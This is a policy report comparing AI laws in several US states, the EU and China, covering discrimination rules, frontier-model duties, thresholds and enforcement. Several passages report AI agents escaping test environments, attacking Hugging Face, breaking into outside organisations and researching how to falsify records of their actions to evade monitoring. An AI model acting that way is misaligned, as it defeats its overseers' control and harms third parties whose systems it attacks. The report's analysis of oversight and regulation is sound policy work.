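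The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. Because the question combined AI with data centres, some of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but a "guardrail" could mean a ban on biased hiring software or a limit on frontier models.

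The Democrats' change of power hasn't restored the priorities of 2022. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the party in the Senate, promised compulsory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He was answering a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) that asked for outside testing and protection against cyberattacks and biological risks. The letter also suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. Hickenlooper represents Colorado, but his letter doesn't mention algorithmic discrimination. The concerns it raises about ordinary people are jobs, energy bills and water.

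The new Congress meets in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Democrats will therefore need Republican votes for almost any AI law. They have found Republican partners on frontier testing, but a federal duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would need the signature of Trump, who has spent two years dismantling similar rules.

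## Why did Colorado cut back its AI discrimination law while other states passed catastrophic-risk laws?

Congress has passed no general law on AI discrimination or catastrophic risk, and the broadest American rules on AI have come from the states. In 2024 the legislatures of Colorado and California each passed an ambitious AI bill. Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's SB 24-205, on algorithmic discrimination, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, on catastrophic risk. By 2026 Colorado had repealed the central duties of its law before they took effect, and California and New York had enacted laws on frontier models.

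### The two bills of 2024

Both bills would have required companies to take reasonable care, the standard courts apply in negligence cases, to prevent a particular kind of harm. They would also have required paperwork and a report to the state when something went wrong.

| | Colorado SB 24-205 | California SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Algorithmic discrimination in jobs, loans, housing and similar decisions | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage |
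| Companies covered | Developers and users of high-risk systems, with lighter duties for many small firms | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train |
| Main duty | Reasonable care | Reasonable care |
| Other duties | Risk management, yearly impact assessments, notice, appeals | Safety plans, yearly outside audits, ability to shut a model down |
| Report to the state | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident |
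| Governor's decision | Signed, 17 May 2024 | Vetoed, 29 September 2024 |

The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that SB 24-205 passed 41 to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate. According to MultiState, Colorado lawmakers had modelled it on a Connecticut bill. They approved it on the last day of their session, a day after a veto threat had left the Connecticut bill with almost no chance of passing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged Polis to veto the Colorado bill, complaining that there had been "no comprehensive analysis to determine regulatory gaps." The complaint was fair, since the law's text contained no findings on how often software discriminates.

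Governor Polis signed the bill "with reservations". Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* quotes his warning that the law "creates a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI" in the state. He asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. He also disliked that the law judged AI systems by their results regardless of intent. He objected to the law's cost and design but didn't ask for more proof that algorithms discriminate.

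Opponents of SB 1047 did ask for proof. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to the bill's author, California senator Scott Wiener, that there was little evidence of mass casualties from advanced models but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). In this letter, she cited a paper for the first claim, which she also made in her letter to Newsom, but nothing for the second.

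Lofgren's more practical objection was that there were no standard tests to confirm that a model could cause a catastrophe, so developers would be liable under guidance that didn't yet exist. Colorado's employers had a similar problem, because auditors disagreed about how to test a hiring tool for bias. Lofgren also feared that companies would stop releasing open models if they could be liable for how others used them. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), Martin Casado's firm, warned Wiener of "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for the industry.

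When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom (2024) asked for "empirical evidence and science", but he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", so he wasn't asking for proof of past harm. He mainly objected to choosing which models to regulate by their size and cost. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill, unlike the law Colorado had just passed, took no account of whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

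In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the charge that his bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and pointed to the leading AI researchers who had helped write it. The bill's findings were mostly about what future AI might make possible. Expert opinion is evidence, but in 2024 Wiener had few incidents or published tests to add to it.

### What Colorado repealed and what it kept

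In August 2025, Colorado's legislators postponed SB 24-205 from February to June 2026. xAI then challenged it in federal court. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that on 27 April 2026 the court temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it. Four days later, senators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

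The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), imposes no duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and requires no impact assessments. Suppose an employer's software ranks a woman 90th out of 100 applicants, and a recruiter interviews only the top 20. From 1 January 2027, the employer must give notice that it uses such software. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must explain in plain language what part the software played and how she can find out which product it was and what kinds of data it used. She can correct wrong information about herself. She can also request a review by a trained person who has the power to overturn the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

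She wouldn't learn from any of this whether the software ranks women lower in general, because the employer no longer has to check. Under the old law, the employer would have had to assess the tool every year and report any discrimination it found to the attorney general. Colorado dropped its reporting requirement for documented harms just as other states were introducing such requirements for catastrophic ones.

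The new law, SB 26-189, is stronger than New York City's hiring law in one respect. It covers any output that is more than a trivial factor and affects the decision, so an employer can't avoid it by giving a recruiter's rating equal weight. It also states that developers as well as employers can be liable under existing discrimination law, and cancels contract terms that shift the cost of one company's discrimination to another. This could help plaintiffs who sue a software vendor, as Derek Mobley has done.

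Enforcement may be the weak point. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation he thinks it can fix. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff, his office can't do much more than wait for complaints, and New York City's experience suggests that a law like this does little when officials take that approach.

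At least two civil rights groups, the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition, supported the replacement, according to the hearing record of the Colorado General Assembly (2026). A court had already blocked the old law by then, so their testimony doesn't show which law they would have preferred.

### How California and New York regulated frontier models

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. Wiener wrote this bill too, and he kept the 10^26 threshold. He dropped the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory outside audits, leaving mostly disclosure and incident reporting.

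New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
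|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Revenue above which a developer must publish a safety plan | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

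New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), which quotes the statute, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) both give that date. But Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) describes the Act as taking effect on 10 November 2026, when New York opened a registration website for large developers. The registration deadline is also 1 January 2027, which probably caused the confusion. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

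The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which the heavier duties begin. Under SB 1047, a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for a $100 million training run.

Supporters hoped the new laws would supply the evidence that Newsom had found lacking. In a release from Senator Wiener's office, the head of the AI company Elicit said SB 53 would "help give us all the evidence we need" to make policy. Outsiders will see only part of that evidence. Bot Mutiny points out that New York's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. California also keeps its reports confidential, though it will publish anonymised summaries.

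### Why did one kind of law shrink and the other pass?

SB 24-205 could have covered any employer, bank, landlord or school that used a high-risk system, while SB 53 and RAISE put their heaviest duties on a few very large developers. In a hypothetical example, 5,000 firms each pay $10,000 for an impact assessment, or $50 million in total, while eight companies each pay $1 million for a frontier safety plan, or $8 million in total. A rule that costs each firm less can therefore cost more overall and create many more opponents, with employees in every legislative district.

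But SB 1047 would also have covered few companies, and Newsom vetoed it. Comparing it with the other state laws suggests that the duties a bill imposed mattered at least as much as the number of companies it covered.

| Law | Companies covered | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Few | Reasonable care, audits, shutdown | Vetoed |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Few | Publish plans, report incidents | Enacted |
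| SB 24-205 | Many | Reasonable care, impact assessments, notice, appeals | Repealed before taking effect |
| SB 26-189 | Many | Notice, explanation, human review | Enacted |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Many | Don't discriminate, give notice | In force |

For both kinds of harm, disclosure requirements passed but an open-ended duty of care failed. California comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the same governor considered two bills with the same author and compute threshold. The comparison is imperfect because *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom received between the two bills from experts he had asked for advice, recommended transparency and incident reporting.

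The preference for process rules over substantive ones doesn't fully explain the difference, because Colorado repealed its impact assessments, which are a process rule, while Illinois has kept HB 3773, a substantive rule that covers many employers. HB 3773 may have survived because it only extends an existing ban. Colorado's law was probably the easiest to attack because it combined an unfamiliar duty with new paperwork for thousands of firms.

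xAI's lawsuit affected the timing. A bill introduced four days after a court order looks like a response to it, and the legislature had only days left to act. But Polis had asked for changes two years earlier, and legislators had already postponed the law before anyone sued. The suit more likely forced a decision than created the wish to retreat. It may not be over either, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that it could delay the replacement.

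Colorado also faced more federal pressure because Trump had singled out its law in his December 2025 order. The order didn't deter every state, since Hochul signed RAISE later that month. Discrimination law had also become a more partisan issue than cybersecurity, and frontier laws had some support on the right. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

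New evidence is the weakest explanation for Colorado's cutback. No research between 2024 and 2026 showed that automated decisions had become fairer, and several experiments found new biases in language models. Evidence may have helped SB 53 somewhat, since Anthropic had reported the first extortion campaign run with its coding agent a month before Newsom signed the bill. But the most striking events, including OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, came after Newsom and Hochul had signed their states' laws.

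Those events have since led some of the same legislators to ask for more than their own laws require. Senator Scott Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called the behaviour of recent AI systems "a warning shot to us all" in a 2026 letter released by Wiener's office. They asked the leading companies to negotiate a common limit on the pace of development and let outsiders verify it.

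### California v. OpenAI

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But when the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, the caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited California's much older unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and not SB 53.

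California's unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured people that it tested its models in secure conditions under constant oversight, when it knew the environment was flawed and missed signs that agents had got out. He also argues that OpenAI's experiments are a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, because they endanger any computer connected to the internet and leave the public to pay for protection. Local governments in California have used public nuisance law to make paint companies pay for removing lead from homes.

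SB 53 may still matter indirectly, because a plaintiff can use the breach of another statute to show that a business practice was unlawful. Bonta's claim that OpenAI broke its internal policies overlaps with SB 53's requirement that large developers follow the safety plans they publish.

The older laws let Bonta ask for more. SB 53 provides for fines, whereas he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). SB 53 also doesn't specify how developers should isolate a model during testing, so a company could test a model carelessly without breaking any specific rule in the law.

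The attack may not even count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but no one was hurt. The damage was far below $1 billion. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents researched how to falsify records of their actions, so Bonta could argue that this provision applies, but OpenAI could dispute how much the risk had grown.

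The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts and other public material. The court hasn't ruled on these allegations. Boone quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Still, if the state needed subpoenas to learn about these events ten months after SB 53 took effect, the law's reporting duty left out a lot of what officials wanted to know.

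States have also used general law to address documented harms. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 under laws on deceptive practices and nuisance, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had addicted children. The suit supports the argument that existing law can deal with AI, but Florida and California both went to court after the events they complained of, and a judge will have to decide what safe testing means without a statutory definition.

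### Does 10^26 still pick out the frontier?

SB 53 and RAISE both depend on a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which Anthropic, one of the leading developers, now considers too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that an Anthropic colleague confirmed that Kaplan's figure includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts.

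A reader replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed the threshold. If one does, Anthropic is a frontier developer and must publish a safety plan. But the duty to publish a report on each new release applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, Anthropic could release a smaller model without a report, even if that model were stronger than anything sold a year earlier. Other developers might not publish a report voluntarily, even if Anthropic does.

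The gap will widen as training becomes more efficient. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors estimate that training algorithms improve 2.5 times a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train when Newsom signed SB 53 would take 4 × 10^25 a year later and 1.6 × 10^25 after two years. A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* notes that rules often don't count the computing power behind such methods.

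*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports comments by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on lowering the training-compute threshold. He said the company had regarded 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June had proposed 10^25 for large developers. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. In IT之家's paraphrase, he also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That claim is hard to check, since he acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other companies' training figures.

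If algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year, cutting the threshold tenfold makes up for about two and a half years of progress, after which legislators would have to cut it again. The lower threshold would also cover many more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, compared with 45 to 148 above 10^26. Those counts may be too high if outsiders have overestimated other companies' computing power as they did Anthropic's. A revenue test would spare small developers most of the extra work.

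Newsom objected to this kind of threshold in his veto, but SB 53, which he later signed, uses the same one. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. New York's law, which also uses the same threshold, takes effect on that date.

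## Why did the EU delay its high-risk rules but not its rules for frontier models?

Colorado and California dealt with discrimination and catastrophe in separate laws, so one could fall while the other passed. The EU covers both in a single law, the AI Act of 2024. In July 2026 it postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as hiring software, six days before the first were due to start. It did not postpone the duties on frontier models, and on 2 August its AI Office gained the power to enforce them.

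### From uses to models

When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, it wanted to regulate AI according to what people use it for. Other governments were mostly issuing ethics guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

The European Commission's official outline, *AI Act*, describes the law's four levels of risk. The EU bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, including sorting CVs, scoring credit applicants and some police work, carry heavy duties. Chatbot providers mainly have to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and spam filters carry no special duties. A language model that can sort CVs, write spam and chat doesn't belong at any one level.

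Member states had started to discuss general-purpose AI in 2021, but ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made it one of the main subjects of the negotiations. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy then proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators compromised that December on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for models with "systemic risk".

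The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because it has many users, which partly answers Governor Newsom's objection to judging models by size. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk in SB 53. It includes serious effects on fundamental rights that could spread widely, so mass discrimination by a general-purpose model might count.

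### What each part requires

Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to manage the software's risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical records, test accuracy and let a person override the results. It will usually assess its own compliance. An employer that buys the software will have to assign a competent person to oversee it and will have to tell its workers about it. Public bodies that use high-risk systems, and banks that use them to score borrowers, will also have to assess the effect on people's rights before using them. None of these duties would apply to similar software for ranking films.

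Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to a European Commission guide. If a model has systemic risk, they must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering.

"Reduce the risks" tells an engineer very little. Independent experts therefore drafted a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, whose safety chapter turns the duties into steps:

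1. The developer writes a safety framework that sets out how it will assess risks and how much risk it will accept.
2. It identifies the risks of a particular model. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model, normally with outside evaluators, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.
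4. It compares the results with its own limits, leaving a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable.
5. It sends the AI Office a report explaining that decision.
6. After release it watches for serious incidents and reports them, within two days if critical infrastructure fails and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

This comes close to the safety case that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors wanted, except that the developer sets its own limits. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

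### What changed in 2026

The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cooley lists the main dates:

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
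| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of the duties on models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes | None | 2 December 2026 |

For some products the delay will last longer than 16 months. If a type of system is already on the market when the high-risk duties take effect, they don't apply to it until its design changes significantly. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Under the old timetable, it would have had to comply before the launch. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, and most vendors update their software too often to benefit for long.

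Legislators rejected one of the Commission's proposed cuts, so a company that decides its system is exempt from the high-risk rules, for instance because it performs only a narrow task, must still enter the system in an EU database. New York has no such record of employers who decided that its hiring law didn't cover them.

The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also lets more companies use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to look for bias when no other data will do. An employer could use such data to check whether its software rejects one group more often, but the provision doesn't require it to.

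### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The Commission's original proposal for the amendment, in November 2025, didn't mention sexual deepfakes. Several weeks later Grok began generating undressed images of people on X, and legislators added a ban. In the preamble they point to the spread of "nudification" apps and call the need for a prohibition urgent.

The American Take It Down Act punishes people who publish these images, while the EU ban also applies to companies that supply the tools. A company breaks the ban by offering a system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or any images of child sexual abuse. A company that offers a general image generator also breaks it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images because the generator lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban also covers systems already on the market.

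Like the American law, the EU ban would have missed many of Grok's bikini pictures, because for adults it covers only exposed intimate parts and sexual activity.

### Why did only the high-risk rules move?

According to the preamble, hardly anyone was ready for the high-risk rules. Technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late, which made compliance more expensive than expected. Standards matter because the Act's wording is general. For example, it requires training data to be "sufficiently representative", and a standard would tell a vendor how to check this. A company that follows an official standard can also presume compliance with the duties the standard covers.

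Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, replies that standards are useful but not legally necessary, since companies can show compliance in other ways. She considers the lack of national enforcers a bigger problem. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their enforcement contact point, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Member states also complained about the pace, though they had caused part of the delay.

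The rules for frontier models had neither problem. The Code of Practice had been available for a year, and a single regulator, the AI Office, oversaw all the developers. The duties had also applied since August 2025, so a delay would have meant suspending obligations that companies already had.

The number of companies probably mattered too, as it did in Colorado. The high-risk rules cover employers, banks, schools and police forces in 27 countries, along with their software suppliers. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the AI Office contacted more than 30 companies when it first wrote to model developers.

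The European Commission was openly motivated by competitiveness. Its memorandum on the proposal placed the amendment in a wider programme to strengthen the EU's economy and reduce the regulatory burden. Industry had also lobbied hard for relief. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, but a Commission spokesman ruled one out. On 10 November Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) still described a draft that left the AI rules unchanged. Nine days later the Commission proposed the delay. People had known for months that the standards were late, so the timing suggests that political pressure influenced the decision.

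Practical differences between the two sets of rules explain the EU's decision better than lobbying does. The high-risk rules lacked standards and enforcers, while the model rules had a Code of Practice and a regulator. The companies had asked for a pause on both sets of rules, and the US government had pressed the Commission over the Code, so lobbying doesn't explain why the EU didn't delay the model rules.

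Evidence about discrimination played no visible part in the decision to delay the high-risk rules. The preamble cites no evidence that hiring or credit software had become fairer, or that the concerns of 2021 were exaggerated. Legislators argued that the cost of the rules had gone up, which is c in the test p × r × H > c. They could also have argued that r, the share of harm prevented, would be low without inspectors. Older laws on equality and data protection still apply, but legislators didn't estimate how much discrimination would go unprevented during the delay.

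The evidence of catastrophic risk that attracted the most attention, an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, came after legislators adopted the final text on 29 June, so it wasn't why they kept the model rules on schedule either. Legislators already knew about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, which had prompted questions about whether the EU had the expertise to enforce its rules. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

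### Did the delay fix anything?

European civil-rights groups think the Commission should never have reopened the law. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis by several organisations, argues that the Commission could have provided guidance, money and timely standards, but instead weakened important safeguards before they applied. The groups also worry that this sets a precedent for other laws.

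By contrast, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". She expects companies to face much the same excessive duties in December 2027. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, fears that the amendment has made the rules even more complicated. Part of the reason, according to an analysis published by Jean-Monnet-Saar, is that the Commission collected specific complaints at workshops and answered them one by one, with technical changes that even specialists find hard to interpret.

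AlgorithmWatch wants the original duties enforced and Raposo wants lighter ones, but both could reasonably say that the delay settled little. If the standards are late again, or member states still lack regulators in late 2027, companies can make the same case for another postponement. They may get a chance sooner, because the Commission plans to finish a wider review of its digital laws in early 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has begun some preparation, with a draft template for the rights assessments open for comment until 15 January.

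### The first enforcement

Before August 2026 the AI Office depended on cooperation, and an official said in March that the larger model providers had been hesitant to share information, as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*. The office can now demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", a Commission spokesman said in September, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with €20 billion in sales could owe up to €600 million, while California's SB 53 allows $1 million per violation.

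The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had both broken into outside organisations, had already handed over some documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since.

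The Commission hasn't yet fined anyone under the EU's rules for frontier models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

Checking those replies will be difficult. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three research and advocacy groups, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission plans to expand its capacity to evaluate models, especially for hacking, by 2027.

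The incidents may also fall outside the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests. OpenAI lost track of its agents at this stage, and it never meant to release one of the models involved. But the Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers from "the development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. The Commission could argue that OpenAI and Anthropic failed in that duty for models they already sold in Europe. If a court reads the exemption broadly, the AI Office will have little power over what developers do with a model before its release.

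## What did China regulate first, and did catastrophic risk follow?

China has no general AI law, whereas the EU tried to cover every use of AI with a single law and then had to postpone part of it. In 2022 China's main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), began regulating one type of product at a time: recommendation algorithms, then deepfakes, then chatbots. Catastrophic risk entered official guidance in 2024, but by early December 2026 China still had no binding rule on it comparable to California's or the EU's.

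China's rules formally follow the order that many AI ethics scholars wanted, addressing documented harms before catastrophic risks. They protect delivery workers, shoppers and people whose faces appear in fake videos, but officials' main aim in writing them was to control what people read and say online.

### Recommendation algorithms

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), a Carnegie Endowment study, traces the first rule to 2017, when the Communist Party turned against ByteDance's news apps. Software chose the stories in each user's feed, and the Party saw this as a threat to its power to set the public agenda.

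Concern for workers and shoppers came later. In 2020 a Chinese magazine described how delivery platforms kept shortening riders' deadlines, and how riders ran red lights to meet them. Officials added protections for workers after a public outcry, and limits on pricing during a 2021 crackdown on large technology companies.

The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022, translated by DigiChina) took effect on 1 March 2022. Platforms that assign work must protect workers' pay and rest. A travel app, for example, may not use a regular customer's habits to charge her unreasonably more than a newcomer. Users can switch off personalised recommendations and get an explanation when an algorithm has a major influence on their interests. Companies must also "vigorously disseminate positive energy" and fill front pages and lists of popular searches with material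 that fits "mainstream value orientations".

The rule also created the algorithm registry. Within ten working days of launching a service, a company must tell the CAC what type of algorithm it uses and submit its own assessment of the algorithm's safety. According to Sheehan, the filing also covers the training data, and the public can see a limited version of it. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) counts the registry among the earliest experiments in building tools to regulate algorithms.

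Only services with "public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities" have to file with the registry. A news feed that has never hurt anyone therefore has to file, while a biased hiring tool that only employers see may not. A company that fails to file can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, roughly $14,000, but the articles on workers and pricing set no fine of their own and leave punishment to other laws. DigiChina notes that officials also dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags."

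### Deepfakes

Face-swapping videos prompted the second rule by catching the public's attention and leading regulators to consider the threat of deepfakes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Officials adopted the blander term "deep synthesis", which the technology company Tencent had popularised.

*Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (AGORA, 2022) requires a conspicuous label on synthetic images, voices and text that could mislead the public, and forbids removing it. Apps that edit faces or voices must prompt users to get consent from anyone they imitate. Companies must also verify users' real identities. The rule prohibits fake news and content that would "harm the image of the nation".

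Identity checks could help victims of sexual deepfakes by letting police trace harassers, but police can also use the same records to find someone who made a satirical video of an official.

The CAC reused the registry for this rule. Deepfake services with influence over public opinion and the companies that supplied their technology had to file, and app stores had to check the filings. The rule came into force on 10 January 2023.

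### Chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after Chinese officials finalised the deepfake rule. That rule technically covered text, but officials had designed it for fake images and voices, and it applied only to online services. In April 2023 the CAC published a stricter draft for generative AI, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). Chinese scholars and companies debated the draft openly, and the final version, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), was much looser.

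| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Covered | Exempt until the company offers a service to the public |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Companies take "effective measures" to make it more accurate |
| Training data | Companies must ensure its accuracy and diversity | Companies take "effective measures" to improve both |
| Filing and security assessment | Every service, before launch | Services that can influence public opinion |
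| Banned output | Retrain the model within three months | Correct the model, with no deadline, and report to the authorities |
| Preventing addiction | All users | Minors |
| Fine | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None in the measures themselves |

No company could have met the draft's standard for output, because language models generate false statements and nobody knows how to prevent this completely. The final text still requires companies to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and to take measures against discrimination by race, sex, age and other traits. It took effect on 15 August 2023 and reused the registry, the security assessment and the labels from the earlier rules.

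The exemption for research makes sense if the danger is bad content, since a chatbot can't mislead the public until it is released. It makes less sense for loss of control, which can happen before then. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A similar accident at a Chinese company would fall outside these measures, though hacking laws could still apply. The EU's AI Act has much the same gap.

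### Is this "documented harms first"?

Sheehan identifies three main goals behind the rules. The overriding one is to make AI serve the Party's agenda, especially its control of information. Another is to address AI's effects on people's lives, which he thinks Chinese scholars and officials take as seriously as their counterparts abroad. The third is to help China lead the world in AI. He considers leadership in AI regulation only a bonus, because a government seeking it would probably not have started with recommendation algorithms, which few people abroad were discussing.

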